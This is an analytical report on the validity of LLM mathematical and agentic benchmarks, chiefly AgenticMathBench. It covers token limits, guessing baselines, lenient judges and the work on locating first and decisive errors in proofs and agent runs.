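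Kuang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to trace an error to its cause. The model detected that the final value was wrong, but attributed the error to the step where that value appeared.

On problems without images, models found the first error about half the time at best. DeepSeek-V3.2 found it in 54.2% of these items, GPT-5.2 in 50.9% and Gemini 3 Pro in 36.4%. Some models did better on the items with images, where InternVL3.5-38B reached 84.6%, but there are only 13 of those. When asked only whether a text-only trajectory was correct, all 11 models scored between 44% and 57%, about what random guessing would achieve if half of the trajectories were correct.

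To make a repair, the model has to explain why a change is necessary and then name the ability and goal of the next step. In one trajectory with a sign error in the quadratic formula, the right repair is to recalculate the discriminant, the part under the square root, and apply the formula with the correct sign. Models often just restated the general formula or proposed a new method that did not fit the earlier steps.

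GPT-5.2 scored 77.2 for its explanations but 34.7 for its repairs overall. Kuang and colleagues take gaps like this to mean that models can explain what needs to change but cannot turn that explanation into a useful next step. The overall repair scores are weak evidence for this, because they are about 45% of the explanation score for nine of the 11 models.

### Similar exam scores, different parts

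The researchers then compared these results with ordinary scores on MATH and on the 2025 AIME. The planning column in the table gives the next-step scores, and the feedback and action columns combine scores from several tasks.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2025 | Action | Planning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 89.3 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 95.7 | 80.6 | 34.2 | 48.3 |
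| GLM-4.7 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 64.5 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.0 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 28.7 | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.6 | 15.9 | 67.4 | 46.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 85.9 | 20.0 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 27.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.6 | 10.0 | 53.7 | 33.5 | 46.7 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by 3.3 points on AIME, or about one problem in 30. GPT-5.2 leads by 7 points on next steps, 5 on feedback and 9 on action. It also leads by 19 points on whole plans, which the table leaves out. However, both models scored about 58 on the 48 next-step items that include images.

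GLM-4.7 had the same AIME score as Gemini 3 Pro but did worse on all three functions, scoring 29.0 on next steps and 8.3 on whole plans. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 15.9 on AIME but had the best next-step score in the table, ahead of GPT-5.2.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that models with similar final-answer accuracy can have very different agentic abilities, and that developers therefore need to evaluate the process as well as the answer. They also suggest that training a model heavily on mathematics problems may weaken its planning and feedback. They see signs of this in models that skip the intermediate steps.

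Specialized training is only one possible explanation. The planning tasks allowed between 256 and 1,024 tokens for a response, and a model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it gives its answer. Newer models have since overtaken all of the models in the table.

### Profiles of mathematical skill

*GAUSS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematical ability into 12 skills without tying them to an agent's work. The skills fall into three groups: knowledge and understanding; solving problems and communicating the solutions; and learning, intuition and creativity. Most have two or more sub-skills, such as constructing a proof and checking someone else's.

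In a profile based on these categories, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 100% on judging existing arguments, reading advanced material and posing new problems. It scored 0% on computation, on understanding and applying theorems, and on modeling.

These percentages come from very few problems. The whole profile uses 40, and no sub-skill has more than four. The 0% for computation reflects one difficult integral and one difficult inequality, both of which GPT-5 failed. A model able to solve half of all such problems would fail both of them a quarter of the time. The 0% for lateral thinking comes from a single puzzle, which asks the solver to move one digit to make 62 − 63 = 1 true. (The answer is to raise the 6 into an exponent, because $2^6 - 63 = 1$.)

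With so few problems, the score also depends on how the results are averaged. GPT-5 solved one of two problems on interpreting a question and none of four on choosing a strategy. Its score for the combined skill is 25% if the two sub-skills are weighted equally and 17% if the six problems are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is small, and their profile is better understood as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of GPT-5. AgenticMathBench has more than a thousand items for each ability in its action tasks, so chance affects those scores much less.

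In *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025), Kuang and colleagues sorted abilities by field and by kind of reasoning, and tried to keep the overlap between abilities small. They also tested abilities in combination to see how one influences another, which GAUSS does not do.

*Atomic MathReasoner* points out that separating a model's abilities does not settle how to combine them on a new problem, so even a complete list of separate abilities would not show how well the model combines them. The planning tasks in AgenticMathBench are an attempt to measure this by requiring the model to choose abilities and put them in order.

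### Testing a model before it can act as an agent

Researchers can also use part scores to guide training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model (1.96 billion parameters) that Tencent trained for agentic work. Several of the people involved later worked on AgenticMathBench, and both projects use the same three functions and nearly the same list of abilities.

The developers wanted to measure agentic ability early, while they were still training the *base model*. A base model has learned to continue a text but not yet to follow instructions, so it usually can't complete a task with many turns. *APTBench* (2025) gets around this by converting agents' tasks and successful trajectories into short questions that a base model can answer. The mathematical tests in the Youtu-LLM report have three parts:

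- *Planning* has 1,448 multiple-choice questions. Each asks which of five abilities is most important for solving a problem.
- *Action* has 1,101 multiple-choice calculations. The wrong options come from changing an operator, a fraction or a number.
- *Feedback* has 1,198 true-or-false questions about whether a complete solution is correct.

These are much simpler than the tasks in AgenticMathBench, because the model never has to write a plan or find or fix an error. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get about 20% on planning and 50% on feedback.

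The Youtu-LLM base model averaged 68.0% on these tests. Qwen3 4B, about twice its size, averaged 70.5%. Four other base models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averaged about 60%.

The separate scores were most informative when the developers changed the training data. In one experiment, they added solutions that another model had reorganized into analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary. The planning score rose from 65.1% to 82.9%, the action score from 66.1% to 67.8%, and the average from 65.3% to 69.0%.

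*Youtu-LLM* describes the change in the feedback score as a slight fluctuation. But if the three parts count equally in the average, the feedback score must have fallen from about 64.7% to 56.3%, which is not far above guessing. So the average went up even though the model got considerably worse at recognizing incorrect solutions.

The developers saw a similar trade-off when they trained the model on mathematical trajectories from their own agent. Repeating this data up to three times improved the results, but repeating it five times lowered the action and feedback scores while raising the planning score only slightly further. Part of the gain in planning may come from the model's familiarity with the labels, because the agent that produced the trajectories used the same list of abilities as the test questions.

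Some evidence suggests that these short tests predict how a model will perform as a real agent. The developers of Youtu-LLM trained one version with a final stage of agentic data and one without, then taught both to follow instructions. The extra stage raised the APTBench score by 13.7% in relative terms, and raised scores on six benchmarks of complete agentic tasks by an average of 14.4%, although one of the six fell slightly.

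None of those six benchmarks was mathematical. *Youtu-LLM* notes that no suitable agentic mathematics benchmark existed at the time for models that follow instructions. AgenticMathBench now scores such models separately on planning, action and feedback. Kuang and colleagues compared those scores only with scores on MATH and AIME, not with how well the same models solve problems as complete agents.

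## Do the part scores measure the abilities they name?

A low planning score is informative about planning only if better planning would have raised it. If a larger token limit or a different grader would also have raised it, the score partly measures those things. Whether a test measures the ability it names is a question of *construct validity*, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about that ability. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

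Kuang and colleagues published enough detail about AgenticMathBench for readers to check many of its scores. The calculations below are this report's own, based on the benchmark's tables and appendices, unless otherwise credited.

### Plans that may have been cut off

On problems without images, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 7.2 out of 100 for whole plans, and GLM-4.7 scored 8.3. Both are reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking has no setting that turns its reasoning off. AgenticMathBench allowed 256 tokens for a list of abilities, 512 for a whole plan and 1,024 for a next step. Qwen recommends that its model be given 32,768 tokens for most questions, which is 64 times the limit for a whole plan, and 81,920 for competition mathematics.

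Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how limits of this size can affect a score. They tested Qwen models on the 1,319 school problems in the GSM8K test set, with reasoning mode off and on.

| Model and token limit | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Reasoning responses finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |
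| Qwen3.5-27B, 512 | 95.5% | 18.4% | 0.7% |

With 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B got 99.0% of its finished responses right and 31.8% of the others, which accounts for its score:

$$0.374 \times 0.990 + 0.626 \times 0.318 \approx 0.569.$$

The unfinished responses earned some points because a program searched them for a number that might be the answer, but an unfinished plan contains no such number. Olympiad problems also tend to need more reasoning than school problems, so a 512-token limit that included the reasoning would have cut off nearly all of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's plans.

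Kuang and colleagues say that they checked near-zero scores by hand for empty or badly formatted responses and concluded that the models really lacked the ability. But this check can miss a response that stops in the middle of its reasoning, which is neither empty nor badly formatted. A person reading it would correctly find no plan, but that doesn't show that the model was unable to make one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checking how many responses hit the length limit before trusting any score for a reasoning model.

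The limit can't explain every low score. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an older model without a long reasoning mode, scored only 11.2 for whole plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 in its thinking mode under the same stated limit, so the limit may not have counted every model's reasoning. Models also sometimes stop well before they run out of tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes models that stopped partway through listing the moves of a long puzzle, sometimes with a note that this was to keep the answer short.

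Researchers could easily test a higher token limit. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another experiment, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost nothing. Researchers can therefore raise the limit until the scores stop changing.

### High scores without reading the problem

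The simplest planning task asks which abilities a problem requires. The reference answers for its 190 text-only items contain 820 labels, and four labels account for most of them: concept understanding (185 items), deductive and inductive reasoning (184), calculation (147), and constructing proofs and disproofs (135). A program that gave these four labels for every problem would name 4 × 190 = 760 labels and get 651 right. Its pooled F1 score would be

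$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 651}{760 + 820} \approx 0.82.$$

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 78.8, so a program that never reads the problem would beat it. Averaging F1 over the items instead of pooling them could change the program's score somewhat. The program also has an advantage because the common labels are built into it. Claude may well have understood the problems, but its score is not good evidence that it did.

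The weakness is clearer in the models' precision, which was close to chance for seven of the 11 (between 43.5% and 50.6%). Picking at random from the nine labels would be right about 48% of the time, because 820 of the 1,710 possible labels are correct. One of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 76.1 for whole plans, so the two tasks can't both be good measures of its planning.

Guessing can also earn a good part of the next-step score, half of which depends on naming the right ability. In the reference plans for text-only problems, 223 of the 880 steps are deductive and inductive reasoning. A model that always named that ability would be right about 25% of the time, or up to about 34% if none of those steps came first in a plan. Gemini 3 Pro named the right ability 30.2% of the time, GPT-5.2 39.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.5%.

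Models scored 44% to 57% when judging whether a trajectory was correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 486 text-only items, pure guessing has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Kuang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the task is hard, but wrong labels or a program that misread the models' answers would also produce low scores. Some published benchmarks do contain errors of this kind. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that other researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customers' requests.

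τ-bench also had a guessing problem. As Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, explain, 38% of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. An agent passes these tasks by leaving the database as it was. An agent that returned nothing at all therefore scored 38%, while a real agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

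The same researchers wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which asks benchmark developers to make sure agents are unlikely to succeed by guessing, to test the accuracy of any LLM judge, and to compare results with suitable baselines. They applied it to ten well-known agentic benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

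### One reference for many good answers

A problem usually has several good solutions, but each AgenticMathBench item has one reference. The judge's instructions allow a whole plan to take a different route, but half of the score for the next-step task depends on naming the same ability as the reference. Suppose a trajectory has found that Laura's flour costs 12 dollars, and the reference next uses modeling to write the total as the price of the flour plus the price of the pan. A model that proposes adding 12 and 5 straight away, and so names calculation, loses that half of the score even though its step is sensible.

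The concept lists have a similar problem. In one item, the task is to list the concepts needed to prove that the irrational numbers form a $G_\delta$ set (a countable intersection of open sets). The reference answer lists three results: the rational numbers are countable, they form an $F_\sigma$ set (a countable union of closed sets), and De Morgan's laws turn the complement of a union into an intersection.

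There is a more direct proof. Removing one rational number $q$ from the number line leaves an open set, and removing all of them leaves the irrational numbers:

$$\mathbb{R}\setminus\mathbb{Q} = \bigcap_{q\in\mathbb{Q}} \big(\mathbb{R}\setminus\{q\}\big).$$

Since the rational numbers are countable, this is already a $G_\delta$ set. A model using this proof might list countability, open sets and intersections, and match only one of the three reference concepts. If models used other proofs, that may partly explain why every model scored low on concept lists. It would also explain why GPT-5.2 did much worse on its lists than on its explanations of the same theorems.

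Another concern is that an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference plans, and the benchmark then tested both models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored far higher on whole plans than any other open model, but Gemini 3 Pro got no obvious benefit on whole plans or next steps. Human checkers approved every reference plan, which is good evidence that the plans are valid but doesn't show that a different plan is worse.

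### A lenient judge

In the formalization task, an LLM judge assigns the "compile" score without compiling anything. It checks whether at least one of up to five attempts looks like a plausible Lean declaration, with a proper header and the start of a body. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 100%, but a statement can look right and still fail in Lean, for example because it refers to a definition that doesn't exist.

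It is also unclear how the five attempts are combined into one score. One appendix counts a success if any attempt passes, while another describes a majority vote. A model with an independent 50% chance of passing each attempt would score about 97% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

The 85% agreement that Kuang and colleagues found between their judge, DeepSeek-V3, and people on 100 outputs came with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.92, for an F1 score of 0.86. These figures fit roughly the following counts:

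| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 47 | 4 |
| People rejected | 11 | 38 |

The judge therefore accepted about 22% of the answers that people rejected. Elsewhere, Kuang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with people on more than 96% of a sample containing a tenth of all evaluation cases. That sample may have included easier tasks, but the gap between 85% and 96% is large. The check on 100 outputs did not cover the action tasks, so it doesn't measure how well the judge grades Lean code.

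A second judge, GPT-5-mini, was about as accurate and agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 96% of the same outputs. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Two judges that are 85% and 86% accurate would agree only about 75% of the time if their mistakes were independent:

$$0.85 \times 0.86 + 0.15 \times 0.14 \approx 0.75.$$

To agree on 96%, the two judges must have made mostly the same mistakes, on about 12 or 13 of the 100 outputs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates a measure's reliability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from its construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. The second judge's agreement with the first is evidence of reliability, but both could still be too lenient in the same way.

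Kuang and colleagues reply that wordy answers may score too high, but that comparisons between models should hold because every model has the same judge and the same instructions. However, some models are wordier than others, so a preference for wordy answers could change the models' ranking.

### Scores that don't cover the same items

The Llama 4 scores reported for text-only problems seem to come from problems that include images. The error-finding task has 334 text-only items and 13 with images. Llama 4 Maverick scored 7.7% on naming the type of error, which matches 1 correct out of 13. No number correct out of 334 rounds to 7.7%, since 25 gives 7.5% and 26 gives 7.8%. The other three Llama scores on this task are all 30.8%, which matches 4 out of 13.

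Other tasks show the same pattern. All six detailed plan scores for the two Llama models are multiples of 0.5, as are all the scores from the set of 20 plans with images. Llama 4 Maverick named the next ability correctly 43.8% of the time, which matches 21 correct answers on the 48 items with images.

Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-5.2 on next steps by 46.1 to 41.0, one of the benchmark's more surprising results. But GPT-5.2 scored 58.4 on the image items, so it would lead by about 12 points in a like-for-like comparison.

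Some scores may also leave out items that a model didn't answer. Gemini 3 Pro's two error-finding scores on images, 57.14% and 71.43%, correspond to 4 and 5 correct out of 7, although the set has 13 items. If the benchmark skips missing answers for one model and counts them as wrong for another, the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

The summary table that compares agentic abilities with exam scores has problems of its own, and they affect its main example, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro:

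- *Planning.* Averaging all three planning tasks, instead of using next steps alone, would raise GPT-5.2's lead from 7 points to 9.
- *Feedback.* This column leaves out error finding. For all seven models in the table, it equals the average of the correctness score, the score for explaining a repair, and the overall repair score. Averaging one overall score from each of the three feedback tasks would cut GPT-5.2's lead from 5.4 points to 2.2.
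- *Action.* A plain average of the ten text-only measures gives 89.3 for GPT-5.2, which matches the table. It gives 88.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, where the table has 80.6. By this average, a 9-point lead shrinks to about 1.

The evidence still supports a difference in planning between the two models, although the doubts about token limits and reference plans remain. The evidence that they differ in feedback and action is weak.

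For nine of the 11 models, the overall repair score is 45% of the explanation score. This would happen if the explanation had a weight of 45% and the rest of the repair earned nothing on any item. The two models specialized in mathematics did earn a few points for the rest, although they are weak on most of the other tasks. It is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 could never do the same, so a fault in the scoring seems more likely.

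### Are planning and feedback separate abilities?

Scores on a planning test should agree with scores on other planning tests and differ from scores on tests of other abilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls these convergent and discriminant evidence. The table gives rank correlations between pairs of AgenticMathBench tasks across nine models, leaving out the two Llama models.

| Pair of scores | Functions | Rank correlation |
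|---|---|---|
| Whole plans and next steps | Both planning | 0.92 |
| Whole plans and explanations of repairs | Planning and feedback | 0.93 |
| Correctness judgments and explanations of repairs | Both feedback | −0.35 |

Models' scores on the two planning tasks correlate strongly, which is some evidence that the tasks measure the same ability. But scores on whole plans correlate just as strongly with scores on one of the feedback tasks, and scores on two of the feedback tasks, judging correctness and explaining repairs, correlate negatively. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, for example, scored highest at judging correctness and lowest at explaining repairs. With only nine models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

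These results give little reason to treat planning and feedback as separate abilities. A single cause could produce both high correlations. It might be general ability, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that its comparison of 56 benchmarks could not separate out. It might also be whether a model finishes its answer within the token limit. Raising the limit would help to tell these apart, because the correlations should fall if the limit is the cause.

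### Reruns that would settle the doubts

Some newer benchmarks come with a published self-assessment. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in an appendix and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. For AgenticMathBench, the most useful additions would be these:

- *Raise the planning limits to 32,768 tokens and report how many responses still hit them.* If Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score for whole plans rose from 7 to 70, the original score measured the limit. If it stayed near 7, Kuang and colleagues would be right that the model can't plan.
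- *Score a program that always gives the commonest answer.* This needs no new model responses, and it would give every classification task a floor.
- *Ask several mathematicians to write the next step without seeing the reference.* If they matched the reference only 50% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48.5% for naming the ability would be close to human performance.
- *Run the saved Lean statements through Lean.* The drop from 100% would show how much the judge's impression was worth.
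- *Publish the number of items behind every score, and rescore all models on the same ones.* This would confirm or rule out the mix-up with the Llama models.
- *Have people recheck a sample of the trajectories labeled correct and incorrect.* If the labels hold up, models that score near 50% really can't tell the two apart.
- *Run the same models as complete agents on new problems.* If the planning score predicts which models succeed, and does so better than their AIME scores, it measures something useful about agents even if "planning" is not quite the right name for it.

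## How reliably can a failure be traced to the step that caused it?

On AgenticMathBench, the best model found the first error in a text-only solution only about half the time. Other researchers have built more carefully checked tests of the same skill. In tests that use written proofs, the task is usually to find the first error, while in those that use records of agents' failed runs, it is usually to find the decisive error.

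### The first error and the decisive error

The first error is the earliest incorrect step. The *decisive error* is the earliest incorrect step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, if everything before it stayed the same and the later steps could change. Suppose an agent is working out what Laura spent on four bags of flour and a pan:

1. It finds that flour costs 3 dollars a bag.
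2. It writes 4 × 3 = 13.
3. It checks this by adding 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 and changes the figure to 12.
4. It opens the receipt for a different pan, which cost 7 dollars.
5. It answers 12 + 7 = 19.

The first error is in step 2, but step 3 repairs it, so correcting step 2 would still give 19. Correcting step 4 would give 17, so step 4 is the decisive error. Replacing the answer in step 5 with 17 would also make the run succeed, which is why the decisive error is defined as the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed.

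Some failures have no single decisive error. If the agent had found the wrong price for both the flour and the pan, correcting only one would leave the total wrong. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore define the target as the smallest set of steps that, if corrected, would lead to the right outcome. In practice, they mostly look for one step, because the benchmark they use labels only one.

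Definitions of the first error also vary. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step that makes a proof mathematically unreliable, and its annotators did not count slips that the proof could recover from. The slip in step 2 would not count as the first error under this definition.

### From school problems to Olympiad proofs

Much of the work on grading steps began with PRM800K, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It contains about 800,000 labeled steps from 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. ProcessBench followed in 2024, with about 3,400 solutions in which the grader must find the first error or report that there is none. Its problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad collections, and about nine-tenths of them ask for a single final answer.

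*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test based on 80 recent competition problems, most of which require proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps in total. Mathematical experts labeled every step, and reviewers checked the labels in three rounds. The work took more than 500 hours.

The experts marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake. A correct addition therefore counted as wrong if it used the result of a wrong multiplication.

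Both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify score graders with a *balanced F1*. If a grader accepts a share $a$ of the correct solutions and finds the first error in a share $b$ of the flawed ones, its score is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A grader that accepts everything has $b = 0$ and scores zero. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions from stronger models, more proofs and stricter labels, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

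The published scores of the graders below are consistent with a collection of 42 fully correct solutions and 158 flawed ones, so $a$ and $b$ can be calculated for each grader.

| Grader | Correct solutions accepted | First errors found | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 of 42 | 99 of 158 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 of 42 | 78 of 158 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 of 42 | 83 of 158 | 52.5 |
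| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 of 42 | 41 of 158 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 of 42 | 2 of 158 | 2.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, accepted nearly all of the correct solutions only because it accepted nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the weaker graders, which marked almost every step as correct.

Such graders can miss invalid steps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for one input and then treated the two sides as the same polynomial. This doesn't follow, since $x^2$ and $x$ are equal at $x = 1$ but are different polynomials. The human experts caught the mistake, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step.

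Some graders locate the first error more accurately when they judge every step and researchers take the first one they reject. This method raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Letting a grader reason for longer also helped, raising gpt-oss-20B's score on labeling every step from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments made almost no difference, which suggests that the judgments tended to share the same mistakes.

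All these graders date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The labels are still useful for testing new methods.

### Checking a proof one piece at a time

Several methods from 2026 divide a proof into small parts so that a grader can check each part closely. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has an agent expand every deduction in the proof. For each one, it must list the facts that come from the proof itself, the results that come from outside, and the routine background it relies on. It then works by these rules:

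- A step counts as verified only if the expanded argument is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source.
- A step counts as flawed only if the agent can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and a second look confirms it.
- All other steps remain open, and the agent returns to them.
- The agent accepts the proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive rounds.

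Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of questions that mathematicians encountered in their own research. A grader got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 of 11 | 7.7 of 10 | 16 of 21 |
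| A Codex agent reads the whole proof | 7.3 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 15.3 of 21 |
| A Codex agent checks each sentence | 9 of 11 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 21 |
| Strict step-level verification | 8 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 18 of 21 |

The strict method rejected every flawed proof, but it judged no more proofs correctly overall than checking one sentence at a time did. It caught one more flawed proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. The results support splitting a proof into parts, but they don't show that the extra rules help overall.

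All three valid proofs it rejected depended on unstated conventions. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described in the problem as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, but specialists would assume the entries are positive in that setting, so whether the division is an error depends on who the proof is for.

There are other reasons for caution. Nine of the 11 valid proofs came from one system, Aletheia, which wrote only one of the ten flawed ones, so a grader could do well partly by recognizing its writing style. Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen First Proof material in training.

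#### Rewriting the proof as modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite the whole proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any other results the module cites are true. This assumption is safe as long as the model also checks those results and the modules don't rely on each other in a circle. In a final call, the model sorts the reported problems, for example by discarding typos, and matches the serious ones to places in the original proof.

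In one Olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set $S$ could not contain both a number $d$ and its negative. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in $S$ had the same sign. This doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier result but contains numbers of opposite sign. The model detected the error when the earlier result was written out as a premise beside the lemma's argument.

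The researchers repeated the process up to eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run rejected it. More runs find more errors but also raise more false alarms. On Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and an ordinary grader both found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong.

Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later reported 109 errors. After eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors, although the modular method found more. Both also reported several other problems per paper. Some of those may be real errors the authors never noticed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

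The researchers also used 16 proofs from a second round of First Proof, in which expert referees had described 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, one run of the modular method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for an ordinary grader, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of the problems each method reported were real.

The rewriting can itself cause errors, because a model may fix a flaw in the original argument or add a new one. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the original and rewritten versions and correct any differences, and their results were worse without this check.

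#### Adding formal evidence

FaithSieve uses Lean to check some of the parts. Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence someone translated, so FaithSieve works in several stages:

1. A language model divides the proof into small changes of state, where a state is a list of the available assumptions and the current goal.
2. It scores each change for signs of an error, then selects the earliest suspicious one and a few that come before it.
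3. It writes down what must be true for each selected change to be valid.
4. It translates this claim into Lean and checks whether the translation keeps the original assumptions, objects and conclusion.
5. If the translation passes, an agent tries to prove either the claim or its opposite in Lean. Simple numerical claims go to SymPy instead.
6. The system combines the results and names the first faulty step of the original proof.

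Failing to prove a claim counts as inconclusive, since a true claim may be hard to prove. Only a counterexample to the claim or a proof of its negation counts as formal evidence of an error.

In one example, a solution correctly derives $12a - 2b = 20$ and $9a + b = 14$, then concludes that $a = 4/3$. FaithSieve used Lean to prove that this conclusion is false. Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives $30a = 48$, so $a = 8/5$. The paper's own explanation mistakenly gives $30a = 24$ and $a = 4/5$. Lean didn't catch this error because the formal statement was only that $a$ is not $4/3$.

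Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 Olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, with the first errors labeled by doctoral students in mathematics. With GPT-5.4, it gave exactly the right verdict on 81.4% of the Olympiad proofs, while GPT-5.4 alone managed 72.3%. On the university proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. These figures combine two tasks, accepting correct proofs and finding the first error in flawed ones. The published counts make it possible to separate them:

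| Proofs | Method | Correct proofs accepted | First errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 120 of 153 | 133 of 197 (68%) |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 139 of 153 | 146 of 197 (74%) |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 108 of 130 | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| University | FaithSieve | 121 of 130 | 48 of 70 (69%) |

More than half of the improvement came from accepting correct proofs that GPT-5.4 alone had rejected. FaithSieve did not recognize more of the flawed proofs as flawed. Both methods missed eight flawed proofs in the Olympiad set, and in the university set FaithSieve missed six while GPT-5.4 alone missed four. FaithSieve located the first error more accurately, but it still failed to find the right step in more than a quarter of the flawed proofs. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote all of the proofs, so errors by current models may be harder to find.

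The check on the translations is also weak. Two experts judged 20 of 135 Lean statements unfaithful to the original claims, and FaithSieve had accepted 13 of those 20, including six that were trivial or empty. The check still seems to matter, because accuracy on the Olympiad proofs fell to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone, when the researchers loosened or removed it.

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per proof, 137 times as many as GPT-5.4 alone. To test whether using more tokens would help any method, the researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 241 votes on each of 200 simpler reasoning problems. Voting used about as many tokens as FaithSieve but got 51.0% right, compared with 61.0% for FaithSieve with the same model. The problems involved arithmetic, tracking objects and matching brackets, so the comparison may not carry over to proofs.

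### Finding the decisive error in an agent's run

An agent's run is harder to judge than a proof, because it contains searches, messages and tool results, and because a wrong step does not always make the run fail. The standard test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. People labeled the decisive error in each run and the agent responsible for it, and the grader has to identify both from the record. An automatic method designed the teams in 126 runs, and people designed the teams in the other 58 runs, which are usually much longer.

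In one run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table with the information needed. At step 16, another agent misread the table. It left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and included the film just below it. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error was the misreading at step 16, three steps before the wrong answer appeared.

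Later steps often look worse than the one that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one wrong click opened an irrelevant page and the agent then spent many steps trying to recover. A grader that scores each step separately would tend to blame one of these failed attempts instead of the click that caused them.

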